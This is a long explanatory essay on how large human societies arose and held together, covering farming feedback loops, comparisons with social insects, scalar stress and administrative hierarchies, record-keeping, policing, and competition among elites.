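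The loop cannot have operated very fast. If there were 8 million people 10,000 years ago and about 250 million (a middling estimate) 2,000 years ago, the population doubled five times in 8,000 years, or once every 1,600 years on average. Disease, famine and war must have offset much of the population growth that farming made possible.

### An economic superorganism

Krall calls any species that has entered this loop an "economic superorganism". She uses the term because she thinks farming insects and humans both live in groups that keep expanding and whose members can hardly survive outside them. She does not mean that humans are a superorganism in the biological sense, since they have no sterile workers. Culture also let humans divide their labour much more quickly than the insects, whose farming societies evolved by natural selection over millions of years.

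Krall goes further and suggests that the economic system is a force of its own, which "hijacked" genes in insects and culture in humans. On this view, global capitalism is an elaboration of grain farming. Markets began as places to trade a surplus, but businesses later had to make profits and reinvest them to survive. Insects never developed anything similar. She cites climate change and mass extinction as signs that people cannot control the system.

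The difficulty of stopping climate change has a more ordinary explanation. Each country gets the full benefit of the fuel it burns but shares the damage with everyone else, so even governments that understand the problem have a reason to delay. Conflicts of interest between members can produce an outcome that none of them wants, even if no larger whole overrides them. Krall's version is also hard to test, because she expects most cultural change to support the system whatever form the change takes.

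### Big colonies without farms, and farms without big colonies

The comparison with insects is weaker than it first appears, because farming is neither necessary for very large insect colonies nor enough to produce them. African driver ants hunt instead of farming, and their colonies can contain millions of workers. Honeybees do not farm either. Many fungus-growing ants have farmed for tens of millions of years but live in colonies of a few hundred. Leafcutter ants became very numerous only after they began to use fresh leaves, which are far more plentiful than the debris that other ant farmers collect. This suggests that a highly productive kind of farming lets an already social species live in larger groups.

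Krall accepts that, before farming, the insects were already highly social and humans already had culture. She argues that farming then extended the division of labour. This is more plausible than the claim that farming created ultrasociality, but it does not explain the earlier and perhaps larger part of the change.

Part of the comparison's remaining strength comes from how "ultrasocial" is defined. Gowdy (2021), in *The Evolution of Ultrasociality in Humans and Social Insects*, applies the word to societies that manage their food production from start to finish. This definition excludes driver ants, however large their colonies are, and makes it true by definition that only farmers are ultrasocial. The anthropologist Hal Levine objected to an earlier definition of this kind in *Social insects, merely a "fun house" mirror of human social evolution*, a commentary published with the 2016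 article. He wrote that it suits leafcutter ants but exaggerates the difference between human foragers and farmers.

Levine would compare humans with chimpanzees instead. When young children in experiments had to work together for food, they usually helped each other and divided it equally, while chimpanzees competed for dominance. Levine traces this sense of fairness to early humans who had to forage together. He concludes that ultrasociality caused complex societies rather than resulting from them. But he uses the word for a set of psychological abilities, whereas Gowdy and Krall use it for a way of organising production. The abilities could be much older than farming even if large-scale production is not.

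### Who gained from farming?

Early farmers often had worse diets and more disease than foragers. Gowdy and Krall took these harms, together with the advantages of large groups, as evidence that selection between groups had favoured farming even though it left individuals worse off. The commentaries weakened this part of their argument the most.

*Ultrasociality without group selection* (Krasnow 2016) points out that natural selection acts on reproduction, not quality of life. People's appetites lead them to hamburgers and heart attacks, but nobody infers that heart attacks are good for the group. *Agriculture increases individual fitness* (Kovaka, Santana and colleagues 2016) makes the same distinction. As an illustration, if forager couples raise an average of 2 children to adulthood and farming couples raise 2.1, the farmers will double in number in about 14 generations, or 350 years.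 This can happen even if they are shorter and sicker than the foragers, and without any group making them farm.

Kovaka and colleagues also question whether farming was a collective enterprise. At Çatalhöyük, one of the largest early settlements, households worked their own small plots and kept everything except meat in private stores, whereas a leafcutter colony has no private gardens. Secure property gave families a reason to put more work into their land, since they would keep the harvest. Rusch and Voland (2016), in *Human Agricultural Economy Is, and Likely Always Was, Largely Based on Kinship*, likewise argue that the family has always been the main productive unit. If people gave up some independence for their extended family, relatedness may explain much of their willingness.

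These findings are compatible with the feedback loop, because families that farm for themselves can still have more children, trade their surplus and forget how to forage. But they can do all this for their own benefit, so the loop is not evidence that groups had begun to act as units.

Krasnow instead starts from the specialised mental abilities that humans everywhere, including foragers, have for trading, forming alliances and detecting free-riders. When people with these abilities live in a new environment and their cultures have time to change, similar societies may arise independently. The two sides are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests, because farming is the new environment. They mostly disagree about whether farming changed societies through selection between groups or by changing what was worthwhile for individuals to do.

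### The long gap before the first states

Another difficulty is the long delay between farming and states. People in the Middle East were growing crops some 5,000 years before the first states. Carmel's historical record includes Çatalhöyük, a settlement of several thousand farmers with no sign of more occupations than foragers had. Under Krall's loop, the division of labour should have grown early, although families may have divided tasks among themselves in ways that left no trace. In the highlands of New Guinea, people have farmed for about 7,000 years and never built a state of their own. Levine mentions similar gardening societies there and in the Amazon, with little difference in rank, and concludes that farming is necessary for states but not sufficient.

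A slow feedback loop could take millennia to have large effects, so the delay alone does not refute Gowdy and Krall. But it does mean that something other than farming must explain why states arose when and where they did.

Foragers could also become very unequal. Peoples of North America's Pacific coast had hereditary nobles, commoners and slaves, and lived largely on salmon that they dried and stored for the winter. The Calusa of Florida, who lived mainly by fishing, had a king who received tribute from towns across the south of the peninsula. A Spanish account from 1566 describes a royal building big enough for 2,000 people. The anthropologist Alain Testart argued in 1982 that storing food, with or without farming, separates unequal societies from egalitarian ones, and the salmon fishers fit his argument well. But no foraging society that archaeologists or historians have described came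 anywhere near a million people, so societies of that size apparently needed farming.

### Grain and the tax collector

Storage also matters because other people can take what a family has stored. The political scientist James C. Scott made this central to his 2017 book *Against the Grain*. Cereals grow above ground and ripen at about the same time, so a tax collector can see how much there is and come at harvest to take a share. Grain is also easy to measure, carry and hand out as rations. Cassava is much harder to tax because farmers can leave the roots in the ground for a year or more, and the roots spoil within days of being dug up.

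Krall quotes Scott on how crops came to set the timetable of human life, but Scott explains early states more by force than by the needs of farming. According to an essay published by the Breakthrough Institute, he thinks people outside these states were probably freer and better off. In his account, many subjects ran away, and rulers used walls and captives to maintain the population. If so, people who farmed grain had not entirely lost the ability to live in other ways.

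The economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali tested the importance of taxable crops in *The Origin of the State* (2022). They begin with a problem in the usual explanation that surplus food supported rulers. If extra food leads to extra children, the growing population eats the surplus. But a ruler who can seize grain can create a surplus by taking food that would have fed more farmers.

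States might encourage cereal farming as well as result from it, so a correlation between the two would not show which caused the other. Mayshar and his colleagues therefore looked at how much more food the local soil and climate could yield from cereals than from roots and tubers, whatever people actually grew. Societies had more levels of political authority where this advantage was larger. The overall productivity of the land had no similar effect.

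This is strong evidence that the kind of crop mattered, and it counts against a loop driven by surplus alone. Hawaii is one exception, because its rulers governed elaborate hierarchies that lived mainly on taro and sweet potatoes. The Incas are less of an exception than they seem, because they freeze-dried the potatoes they relied heavily on, which made them nearly as easy to store as grain.

### Farming or war?

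*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) compared farming directly with the main rival explanation. It used Seshat, a database of past societies, to test which conditions best predicted later increases in social complexity, which includes a society's size, levels of hierarchy and institutions of government. It tried more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible predictors drawn from the major theories.

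The best model in the 2022 analysis combined increasing agricultural productivity with new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC. Unlike the simulation described in the previous section, this analysis compared war and farming as competing explanations, and the best model needed both.

Complexity Science Hub's *Blossoms through time*, which presents the data, describes military technology as a proxy for the intensity of conflict between societies. This limits what the data can show, because a large state can afford better weapons, so complexity might have caused the technology rather than the reverse. Another Seshat study, *Rise of the war machines*, makes this less likely. It found that a society's population, territory and government had no major influence on the development of its military technology, whereas world population, connections between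 regions, ironworking and horse riding did.

The measure of farming is how many tons of its main starchy crop a society grew per hectare each year, so the result is about productivity. Mayshar and his colleagues found that productivity did not matter once they accounted for the type of crop. The two studies are hard to reconcile fully because they use different data and measures of complexity, but part of the conflict may come from the crops. In most large early states the main starchy crop was a cereal, so higher yields also meant more grain to tax.

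## How do societies grow past the number of people one person can know?

Taxable grain could feed soldiers and clerks, but a larger society must also make decisions and settle quarrels. Both become harder as the population grows. The archaeologist Gregory Johnson called this difficulty scalar stress in his 1982 chapter *Organizational Structure and Scalar Stress*.

Johnson measured the load on a group by the number of pairs in it, because any two members may need to tell each other something. In a group of *n* people, each can pair with *n* − 1 others, and counting each pair once gives

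*n*(*n* − 1) / 2.

Six people make 15 pairs, 12 make 66 and 150 make 11,175. Doubling a group roughly quadruples the number of pairs. *A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations* takes a simple model of teamwork and adds a cost that rises with the number of pairs. Total output then peaks at a certain group size and falls as more people join.

### Why groups strain at about six

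In experiments where small groups solved problems together, leaders emerged most often in groups of six. Larger groups without a leader agreed less and were less satisfied with their work. Groups of five or fewer could even get better results without a leader. Johnson suspected the cause is a limit on how much information a person can handle, since people can hold only about seven items in mind at once.

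Hunter-gatherers without chiefs still live in camps of far more than six people. Johnson's explanation is that agreement has to be reached among families rather than individuals. Among the !Kung of southern Africa, a dry-season camp of about 40 people consisted of three or four extended families. Four families form only six pairs, compared with 780 for 40 individuals. If each family first agrees among itself, the camp can then reach a decision without a permanent leader. Johnson called this a sequential hierarchy and admitted that he did not know how it worked in practice.

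Johnson tested the idea on records of serious disputes. !Kung camps of 40 to 60 people had three or four a year, while a camp of 100 to 150 had about one every two weeks, or roughly seven and a half times as many. The larger camp had only two and a half times as many people, but by Johnson's estimate it had 7.4 times as many pairs of extended families. The two ratios are close, but counting pairs of almost anything would have given a similar answer, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of units, and the square of 2.5 is 6.25. The records suggest that disputes increase much faster than population, but they come from only three camps, which is too few to show that families are the units that matter.

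The same pattern appears on a larger scale in the highlands of New Guinea. Among 12 peoples there, the largest political units had between 180 and 2,400 members but averaged only about four clans. Ceremony may also help, because a ritual that lays down who does what leaves less to decide. Some peoples in central Brazil spent most of the year in small foraging groups and gathered in villages of up to 1,400 for the rainy season, when they held one ceremony after another. Johnson therefore warned archaeologists that elaborate shrines, like those at Çatalhöyük, may be a sign of a community under strain rather than a flourishing one.

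When such methods are no longer enough, most groups split, as Hutterite colonies do (described in a later section). Others stay together because they have nowhere else to go or because a large group has advantages, such as being able to spare more people for hunts that often fail. These groups are likely to put some people permanently in charge of the rest.

### What each level of leaders costs

Leaders, too, can deal with only so many people. The typical number for demanding work is six, but this isn't a fixed limit. Johnson cites a study of 52 organisations around Birmingham, England, whose chief executives had six direct subordinates on average. In late imperial China, prefectures had between five and six units on average, but the number ranged from 1 to 24. The high numbers came from regions where officials did little except collect taxes.

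If every leader has six subordinates, each added level multiplies the number of people the hierarchy can reach by six. Johnson's formula multiplies this number by the size of the smallest unit, which may be a person, a family or a village:

| Levels of leaders | People reached, if the smallest unit is one person | People reached, if it is a village of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 900 |
| 3 | 216 | 32,400 |
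| 5 | 7,776 | 1.2 million |
| 8 | 1.7 million | 252 million |

A million people therefore need eight levels of leaders if leaders supervise everyone individually, but only five if villages run themselves. Supervising everyone takes about 336,000 leaders, or one for every five ordinary people, while supervising only villages takes 1,555, or one for every 750. No early state could have supported one leader for every five people, so rulers had to leave most matters to families and villages.

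Every level also adds delay and loses information. Johnson drew on a 1967 model by the economist Oliver Williamson, in which control weakens as messages pass from one level to the next. As an invented example, suppose each level takes three days to pass on a message and preserves 90 per cent of what matters. After five levels, 59 per cent of a report survives, and a reply reaches the village after 30 days. With eight levels, the figures are 43 per cent and 48 days. These figures assume honest officials, and a later section covers self-serving ones.

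Hiring more officials does not reliably speed things up. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* points out that someone reading a subordinate's report cannot look at new information at the same time.

Distance made the delays worse. Many early states controlled an area about 20 kilometres in radius, as far as someone could travel and still get home the same day. To govern more land, they needed another level of smaller centres in between. Johnson mentions an early state on the Susiana plain, in what is now Iran, that collapsed instead of adding one.

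### Is 150 the limit?

The best-known estimate of how many people one person can know comes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar. In the early 1990s he compared the size of primate groups with the relative size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, and extended the trend to humans to get 148, usually rounded to 150. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, a genetics paper that uses the figure, gives its 95 per cent confidence interval as 100 to 230.

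Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated Dunbar's analysis with newer data and several statistical methods. One family of methods gave an average human group size of 69 to 109 people, and another gave 16 to 42. The confidence intervals ran from 4 to 520 for the first and from 2 to 336 for the second, which is too wide to support any particular number. Dunbar's method also estimates an average, although people usually cite his number as a maximum.

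*Whatever you want* (2019), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, found that the results of such comparisons depend heavily on which data and other traits the analysis includes. For example, the link between brain size and the number of males in a group could be statistically significant or far from it.

Dunbar's number also has support that does not depend on brains. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* (2020) lists counts of people's social contacts, which average about 154. The counts include 154 people on Christmas card lists, 144 guests at American weddings and 250 members of e-mail networks. *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health* defended the figure again in 2025. But these counts measure different things, and a couple's budget may limit their guest list. One person's 150 acquaintances also do not form a group that lives or makes decisions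 together. Time and memory surely limit how many people anyone can know well, but the evidence does not show that the limit is 150.

### Strangers who count as members

People today share a country with millions of strangers. Carmel notes that in most primate societies, members recognise one another as individuals. Humans can also recognise a stranger as one of their own by clothes, accent or hairstyle. The biologist Mark Moffett calls such societies anonymous and compares them with ant colonies, whose members recognise one another by scent. Because members share a scent or an accent, a society can grow without anyone having to remember more.

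Markers such as accent explain why a crowded street does not alarm people, but not how a city organises its food supply. An accent shows where someone comes from, but it doesn't show whether they have paid their taxes. Anonymity is probably also much older than cities, since forager communities can number in the thousands, so something else must have changed when the first cities appeared.

### Accounts at Uruk

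Record-keeping was one thing that changed. In the Mesopotamian city of Uruk, potters, weavers and metalworkers had separate districts. The city's officials had long used clay tokens to count goods and seals to close containers and storerooms, and by about 3200 BC they were also pressing signs into clay tablets. The great majority of the early tablets, which predate written literature by centuries, are accounts of goods such as barley, beer, sheep and cloth, and of workers' rations. They consist mainly of numbers with signs for goods, people and offices.

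A tablet reduces scalar stress because two people no longer have to meet, or trust each other's memory, to do business. A storekeeper can record what he hands out, and an official who has never met him can check the total months later. A tablet also reduces the loss of information between levels, since a written figure does not change when someone passes it on. Johnson asked whether writing arose partly to solve this problem and thought the evidence unclear, but the content of the Uruk tablets makes it likely. The tablets also show how much the city differed from a beehive, since people seal a storeroom and count what leaves it partly because someone might steal.

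### Two thresholds

If growing societies generally needed better records, the same sequence should appear elsewhere. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (2020), by Jaeweon Shin and colleagues, looked for it in Seshat, the database of past societies that Turchin's group also used. The data cover 285 polities in 30 regions, with 51 variables combined into nine measures. Four mainly concern scale: the polity's population, its territory, its capital's population and its number of hierarchical levels. The other five cover government, infrastructure, writing, money and kinds of text.

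All nine tend to rise together, and a single score combining them captures 77 per cent of the variation. Shin and colleagues studied a second score, which captures only 6 per cent. It is higher when a polity's writing, texts and money are more advanced than its overall level of development would predict, and lower when its size is. As polities developed, their average on this second score fell, then rose, then fell again.

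The first turning point is the Scale Threshold. Before it, polities mostly grew larger, and after it they mostly improved their records and money. Upper Egypt was near this point in about 3600 BC and Iceland in about AD 1000. The second is the Information Threshold, after which polities mostly grew larger again. The Kansai region of Japan crossed it between AD 400 and 500. By about 600 it had a palace, a treasury, Chinese script and a law code, and its leading clan controlled much more land than before.

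In *Social Scale and Collective Computation*, Kohler, Bird and Wolpert (2022) proposed that societies needed writing, and perhaps money, to get past the bottleneck, and that they could then grow more or less without limit. Kohler and Wolpert also worked on the 2020 study. All three researchers stress that the model is tentative, according to *Development of writing may have uncorked bottleneck in 'collective computation'* (2022).

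The pattern fits Uruk, where the city came before the tablets. But it may partly result from how Seshat measures information. Once a polity has writing, a full range of texts, and coins, its information score can hardly rise, even if its population keeps growing. Growth in size would then seem to dominate the last phase even if record-keeping kept improving. The order of events also doesn't prove that records made growth possible. In Japan, for instance, the leading clan was already expanding while the new institutions were taking shape.

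Gaps in the database are another concern. *Nature* retracted a 2019 study based on Seshat that claimed complex societies came before belief in moralising gods (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*). The study had counted missing data as evidence that such beliefs were absent, and using only the observed data reversed the result. Shin and colleagues instead filled gaps with several plausible values, which avoids that mistake, but no method can recover lost records kept on perishable materials.

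### An empire on knotted cords

The Inka pose the strongest challenge to the idea that large states need writing. In the early sixteenth century they ruled perhaps ten million people along the Andes, with roads, storehouses and relay runners but no script. They kept accounts on *khipus*, sets of cords whose knots represented numbers by their type and position. Trained keepers used them to record censuses and the labour each community owed.

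Spanish chroniclers describe officials in charge of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 households. Above the lowest rank, each official would have had two or five subordinates, well within Johnson's limits. The actual units were probably less regular.

In Shin and colleagues' data, the Inka are the only American society to cross the Information Threshold, and they did so with a very low score for information. Wernke (2022), in *Explosive Expansion, Sociotechnical Diversity, and Fragile Sovereignty*, notes that scholars have long treated Andean societies as "exceptions to the rule" for seeming to lack information technologies. The Inka are an exception to a rule that large states need writing, but they fit a broader rule that large states need some lasting record officials can check, because knotted cords can hold a census as well as clay tablets can.

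The second rule is more plausible but easier to satisfy, and it would be empty if any method used by a successful state counted as good enough. The Inka empire was also only about a century old when the Spanish destroyed it, so nobody knows whether cords could have held it together for as long as writing helped hold China together.

Few other American societies in the sample reached even the Scale Threshold. Shin and colleagues suggest that most of them never grew large enough to need writing, perhaps because they had no animals that could carry people or heavy loads. The Inka did have llamas, which carried goods. But the sample leaves out the Aztecs, Teotihuacan and the Maya, who had a full writing system, so it provides little evidence about the Americas as a whole.

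### Does more administration bring less and less?

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that growth of this kind eventually stops being worthwhile. Societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists and soldiers. They adopt the cheapest and most useful solutions first, so each later addition costs more or achieves less. Eventually, people may be better off letting the structure collapse. In Rome, Tainter's main example, plunder paid for the early conquests, but later emperors had to defend long frontiers without that income. They put less silver in the coins and raised taxes, until some farmers abandoned their land.

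Delay and distortion give this argument some support, since every added level makes them worse. But *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* found that delay does not always make larger organisations less efficient, because they can change what information they base decisions on. Inventions can also make administration more useful again, as writing did if Kohler and colleagues are right. Tainter himself accepted that new technology or a new source of energy could postpone the decline.

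Johnson's data on 24 societies seem to suggest the opposite, because larger societies had fewer kinds of political official per thousand people. One would expect officials themselves to become rarer if rulers govern through ever larger units, but the data don't show whether they did, since a thousand village headmen count as one kind. Even if officials did become rarer, each might have taken more resources to support, because Johnson also expected those at the top of a taller hierarchy to take a larger share.

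Shin and colleagues suggest instead that some polities collapsed because they grew faster than their ability to handle information. On their account, the states most at risk have too little administration for their size, whereas on Tainter's they already spend heavily on administration and gain little more from each addition. Comparing states that collapsed with states of similar size that survived could distinguish the two accounts, but Shin and colleagues considered Seshat still too small to test their suggestion.

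## How do states restrain their members, and who still competes inside them?

A chain of officials can pass an order to millions of people, slowly and with some distortion, but it gives nobody a reason to obey. The officials also have families, debts and ambitions of their own. A state therefore has to make cooperation worthwhile for its subjects and for the people who enforce its rules.

### Rules that make cheating a bad bargain

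*How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies* (Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann, 2016) argues that humans can do this because they can change the rules of the game they play. It describes an institution as two linked games. In the political game, people bargain over rules. In the economic game, which they play much more often, they farm, fish or trade under those rules.

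The argument relies on a result in game theory called the folk theorem. Selfish people can do well by cooperating if they expect to go on dealing with one another, care about the future and can find out who cheated. Suppose, as an invented example, that a farmer who takes only his share of water from a canal earns 3 a year. If he takes more, he earns 5 a year until his neighbours catch him, after which they shut him out and he earns 1. Let *d* be the value he puts on next year's income compared with this year's, and *q* the chance each year that they catch him. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if

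*d* ≥ 1 / (1 + *q*).

If a person's neighbours are certain to catch him cheating, he will stay honest as long as he values next year's income at least half as much as this year's. If they have only a one in four chance of catching him, he must value it at least 80% as much, and many people may be too impatient for that.

Good rules can make cheats easier to catch and give people more reason to care about their group's future. Irrigators in many places, for example, appoint monitors and hold assemblies to share what they know. In the Italian Alps between 1200 and 1800, most villages with common land came to require a majority vote before anyone could buy or sell rights to it, which tied families to the village and its future. Bargaining also helps people choose among the many possible arrangements, most of which are hardly better than no cooperation.

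People must also benefit from enforcing the rules. Powers and colleagues describe one case in which medieval merchants paid judges to register complaints and to look up a trader's record before doing business with him. The judges could not force a cheat to pay a fine, but other merchants would avoid him if he didn't. Some legal historians doubt that merchant courts worked so neatly, so the case is better evidence that such a system is possible than that it was common.

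The model explains why people follow rules, but not why the rules would benefit them. A slave who works to avoid a beating is also responding to incentives. Powers and colleagues think foragers could keep any one person from dominating the political game. Farmers who depended on irrigated land could not easily leave, and a leader with stored food and armed supporters could change the rules in his own favour.

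### Police in the beehive

Honeybees make cheating unprofitable without any bargaining, because workers destroy the eggs that other workers lay. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, work out what would happen if they did not. Suppose that *e* workers lay eggs and *w* workers do the colony's work. One more egg-layer would produce about 1/*e* of the colony's males, but the colony's output would fall by about 1/*w*. In a large colony, these effects balance when the share of workers that lay is

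(1 − *R*) / (1 + *R*),

where *R* is the relatedness between workers. The result depends on how many males the queen mates with:

| Males the queen mates with | Relatedness between workers | Workers expected to lay without policing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 54% |

Honeybee queens mate with about ten males. When a colony loses its queen, policing stops and about 40 per cent of workers lay eggs, compared with between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent in colonies with a queen. This contrast probably exaggerates the effect of policing, because a colony without a queen is dying and its workers have less to lose by neglecting their work.

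Comparing species avoids this problem. *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared nine wasp species and the honeybee, a small sample. A smaller proportion of workers laid eggs in species where nestmates were better at killing workers' eggs. Surprisingly, in colonies with a queen, a larger proportion of workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related, so differences in policing outweighed the effect of kinship.

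Bees do this work without wages because it favours their closer relatives. When the queen has mated with ten males, a worker's relatedness is 0.25 to the queen's sons but 0.15 to another worker's sons, so she gains by destroying the other worker's egg. Across 90 species of ants, bees and wasps, workers' sons make up 0.14 per cent of adult males in species where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14 per cent in species where workers are more closely related to one another's sons.

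Some insect workers still evade policing. Workers of the Cape honeybee lay eggs in the colonies of a related bee, whose workers fail to remove them. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen, their own mother, who would otherwise eat their eggs. In some species, the workers that destroy others' eggs also lay their own. Ratnieks and Wenseleers add that coercion in insect societies usually makes relatives less equal, whereas among unrelated humans it often makes dealings fairer. Human police are rarely related to the people they protect, so they need a reason other than kinship to do the job.

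### The ruler's share

In a 1919 lecture, the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Others may use force, for instance in self-defence, only where the state allows it. Such a monopoly can stop feuds between families, but it also leaves everyone else at the mercy of whoever holds it.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1993 why a selfish ruler might protect his subjects. A bandit passing through takes everything he can carry, but one who settles down and keeps rivals out does better by taking only part of the harvest, so that people have a reason to plant again. Suppose a village would harvest 100 sacks of grain without taxes, and each percentage point of tax reduces the harvest by one sack. The ruler collects the most at a rate of 50 per cent, which gives him 25 sacks from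 a harvest of 50.

He may also pay for a canal, because he receives half of any extra grain. But if the canal costs 60 sacks and adds 100 to the harvest, he will not build it, even though the village as a whole would gain. In general, if *t* is the ruler's share of output, *B* the extra output and *C* the cost to him, he provides something useful when

*tB* > *C*.

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the tax share in place of relatedness. A ruler's interests therefore partly overlap with those of his subjects. The overlap also depends on whether he expects to stay in power. A king who expects to lose his throne before the next harvest has an incentive to take all he can now, as a roving bandit would.

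### Seven centuries of homicide

In 1278 a royal court in London recorded 145 homicides from the previous 25 years. If London had about 40,000 inhabitants, the homicide rate was about 15 per 100,000 a year. Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, combined some 390 estimates of this kind with modern statistics from ten countries. He found that homicide rates in Europe fell by a factor of between 10 and 50 from the fifteenth century to the twentieth. In Amsterdam the rate fell from about 50 per 100,000 in the fifteenth century to about 1 in the nineteenth.

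The early figures are rough. Some estimates of London's population in this period are twice as high, which would halve the rate. Amsterdam's surgeons recorded wounds but not how people got them, so a historian had to decide which deaths were killings. Doctors can also now save many victims who would once have died. Several of these problems make the past look more violent than it was, but they would have to be very large to explain all of a tenfold fall.

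It is harder to tell how much of the fall the state caused. The sociologist Norbert Elias argued that people learned to control themselves as rulers gained a monopoly of force and people came to depend on one another economically. The decline fits his theory well, and it came largely from a drop in fights between men in public places, which a state can punish more easily than violence at home. But Eisner points out that researchers devised most of the explanations after they knew the trend. Violence also increased across the Western world from about 1960 to 1990, although states had not obviously become weaker. In *Modernity Strikes Back*, Eisner suggests that changing ideals of how to live may explain both the fall and the rise. The long decline is therefore good evidence that large societies can suppress private violence, but weaker evidence that police and courts were the main cause. It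 also doesn't account for the people states killed in wars and executions.

### Murdered kings and coups

For a long time, rulers were in much greater danger of being murdered than their subjects were. *Killing Kings* (Eisner, 2011) examined the deaths of 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between AD 600 and 1800. About 15 per cent were murdered, or roughly 1,000 murders per 100,000 years of rule. That is nearly seventy times the estimated rate for Londoners in 1278.

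The most common motive for murdering a king was to take his place. The University of Cambridge's summary of the study gives the example of John Tzimiskes, a general who killed the Byzantine emperor Nikephoros II in his bedroom in 969, with the help of the emperor's wife, and took the crown. Kings were also more likely to be murdered if their predecessors had been, as a king who took the throne by murder still had rivals who could do the same.

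Such killings became very rare after the sixteenth century, and much of the decline came before 1200, well before homicide fell among ordinary people. Eisner suggests that stronger rules about who should inherit power made murder less useful. If so, rules can restrain even the most powerful people, though in this case only after centuries of killing.

Rulers still face danger from within the state. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempted coups in 94 states. In 227 of these attempts, the plotters held power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne count only open and illegal attempts by soldiers or other elites inside the state, so their figures show how often people whom a state arms and employs have turned against its leader, but not whether these insiders are more dangerous than rebels. Attempts have become less common since the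 mid-1960s, but their current list includes one in Niger on 29 August 2026. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which also counts conspiracies, lists 1,000 events between 1945 and 2023.

Where coups are rare, people compete for power and money by legal means, such as elections, lawsuits and lobbying. Olson argued in 1982 that small groups have an advantage in this competition. Suppose a tariff costs ten million customers a dollar each and gives ten firms a million dollars each. Every firm has a strong reason to lobby for the tariff, but no customer will spend a day fighting it to save a dollar. A few members of the state can therefore gain legally at the expense of the rest.

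### Wives, nephews and parking fines

In evolutionary terms, who has children matters most. Laura Betzig compared about a hundred societies in the 1980s and found that the more despotic ones allowed powerful men more wives and concubines. Among the Inka, according to one chronicler, a man in charge of 1,000 people was entitled to fifteen women, the head of ten households was entitled to five, and the head of five households was entitled to three. The list suggests that people expected men of higher rank to have more wives, but it cannot be literally true, since the head of ten households and the two heads of five below him would have needed eleven women from only ten households.

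Extreme inequality in reproduction helps hold a beehive together, because workers there raise their own relatives, but in an empire of mostly unrelated people it increases the rewards of seizing power. Laws that limit each man to one wife reduce those rewards, though Betzig notes that rich Romans with one legal wife could still have many children by slaves.

Officials also favour relatives in less dramatic ways. The word "nepotism" comes from the Italian for "nephew", because popes, who could have no legitimate children, gave offices to their nephews. Some rulers tried to separate officials from their families. Imperial China barred officials from governing their home provinces, and several courts relied on castrated servants, who could not found dynasties.

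The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel used parking fines in New York to separate the effects of habit and punishment on this behaviour. Immunity let diplomats at the United Nations ignore the fines. Habit still made a difference, because diplomats from more corrupt countries left more fines unpaid even though none of them faced enforcement. In 2002 the city gained the power to take away repeat offenders' diplomatic number plates, which cut unpaid fines by almost 98 per cent. Enforcement was easy here because the city's officials did not answer to the diplomats. Most corrupt officials have more influence over the people who are supposed to catch them.

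### More candidates than posts

Peter Turchin argues that competition among elites can bring down a state. When wages lag behind economic growth, the rich become richer and more numerous, and more people train for positions of power, but the number of positions grows more slowly. If the number of candidates for 10 posts rises from 12 to 20, the number who miss out rises fivefold, from two to ten. Some of them have the money and education to organise a revolt. Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, had repeatedly failed the civil service examinations.

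Turchin calls this elite overproduction. In his theory, it is most dangerous when ordinary people are becoming poorer and the state is running out of money. In 2010 he forecast that political instability in the United States would peak around 2020. The riots of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in 2021 fit that forecast.

Critics reply that one country and one decade cannot confirm a theory of history, especially when "instability" can take so many forms. Researchers also have to choose whom to count as elite, which makes it easier to find a pattern that fits. Turchin has used numbers of nobles, millionaires and law graduates for different periods. The number of desirable positions isn't fixed either, since a growing economy creates new ones. These objections are a serious problem for the claim that societies go through regular cycles, but less of one for the simpler idea that ambitious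 people who cannot rise under the existing rules have a reason to change them, by force if necessary.

### Who polices the police?

All these forms of competition arise because the people who enforce a society's rules are also members of it and can use their power for private ends. Suppose someone offers an inspector a bribe of 1,000, and taking it would give him a one in 20 chance of losing his job. If he cares only about money, he will refuse only if the job is worth more than 20,000 to him. A second inspector could watch the first and improve the chance of catching him, but someone could bribe the second inspector too.

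Rulers have the same difficulty with soldiers. A president who fears the army may create a special guard for protection, and then has to worry about the guard. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, whose definition of an institution Powers and colleagues adopt, called his Nobel lecture "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?" *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win–win outcomes* suggests that elites can capture larger social systems more easily, whatever the members want, simply because of the range of games that many players can face.

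Honeybees don't need an endless chain of supervisors, because any worker can destroy any other worker's egg. People can do something similar by having the powerful watch one another. In 1788, James Madison defended the separation of powers in the American constitution by writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Judges can overrule ministers, voters can dismiss them, and journalists can build careers by exposing them. The main advantage of this arrangement is that it doesn't require any of these people to be selfless.

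Sharing power more widely can also bring rulers' interests closer to everyone else's. Olson's selfish ruler would not build the canal that cost 60 sacks and added 100. Suppose instead that a majority of the villagers govern, grow 60 per cent of the grain, and tax the minority at 30 per cent. They would receive 60 of the extra sacks directly and 12 more in tax. Those 72 sacks exceed the canal's cost, so they would build it even if they had to pay for all of it.

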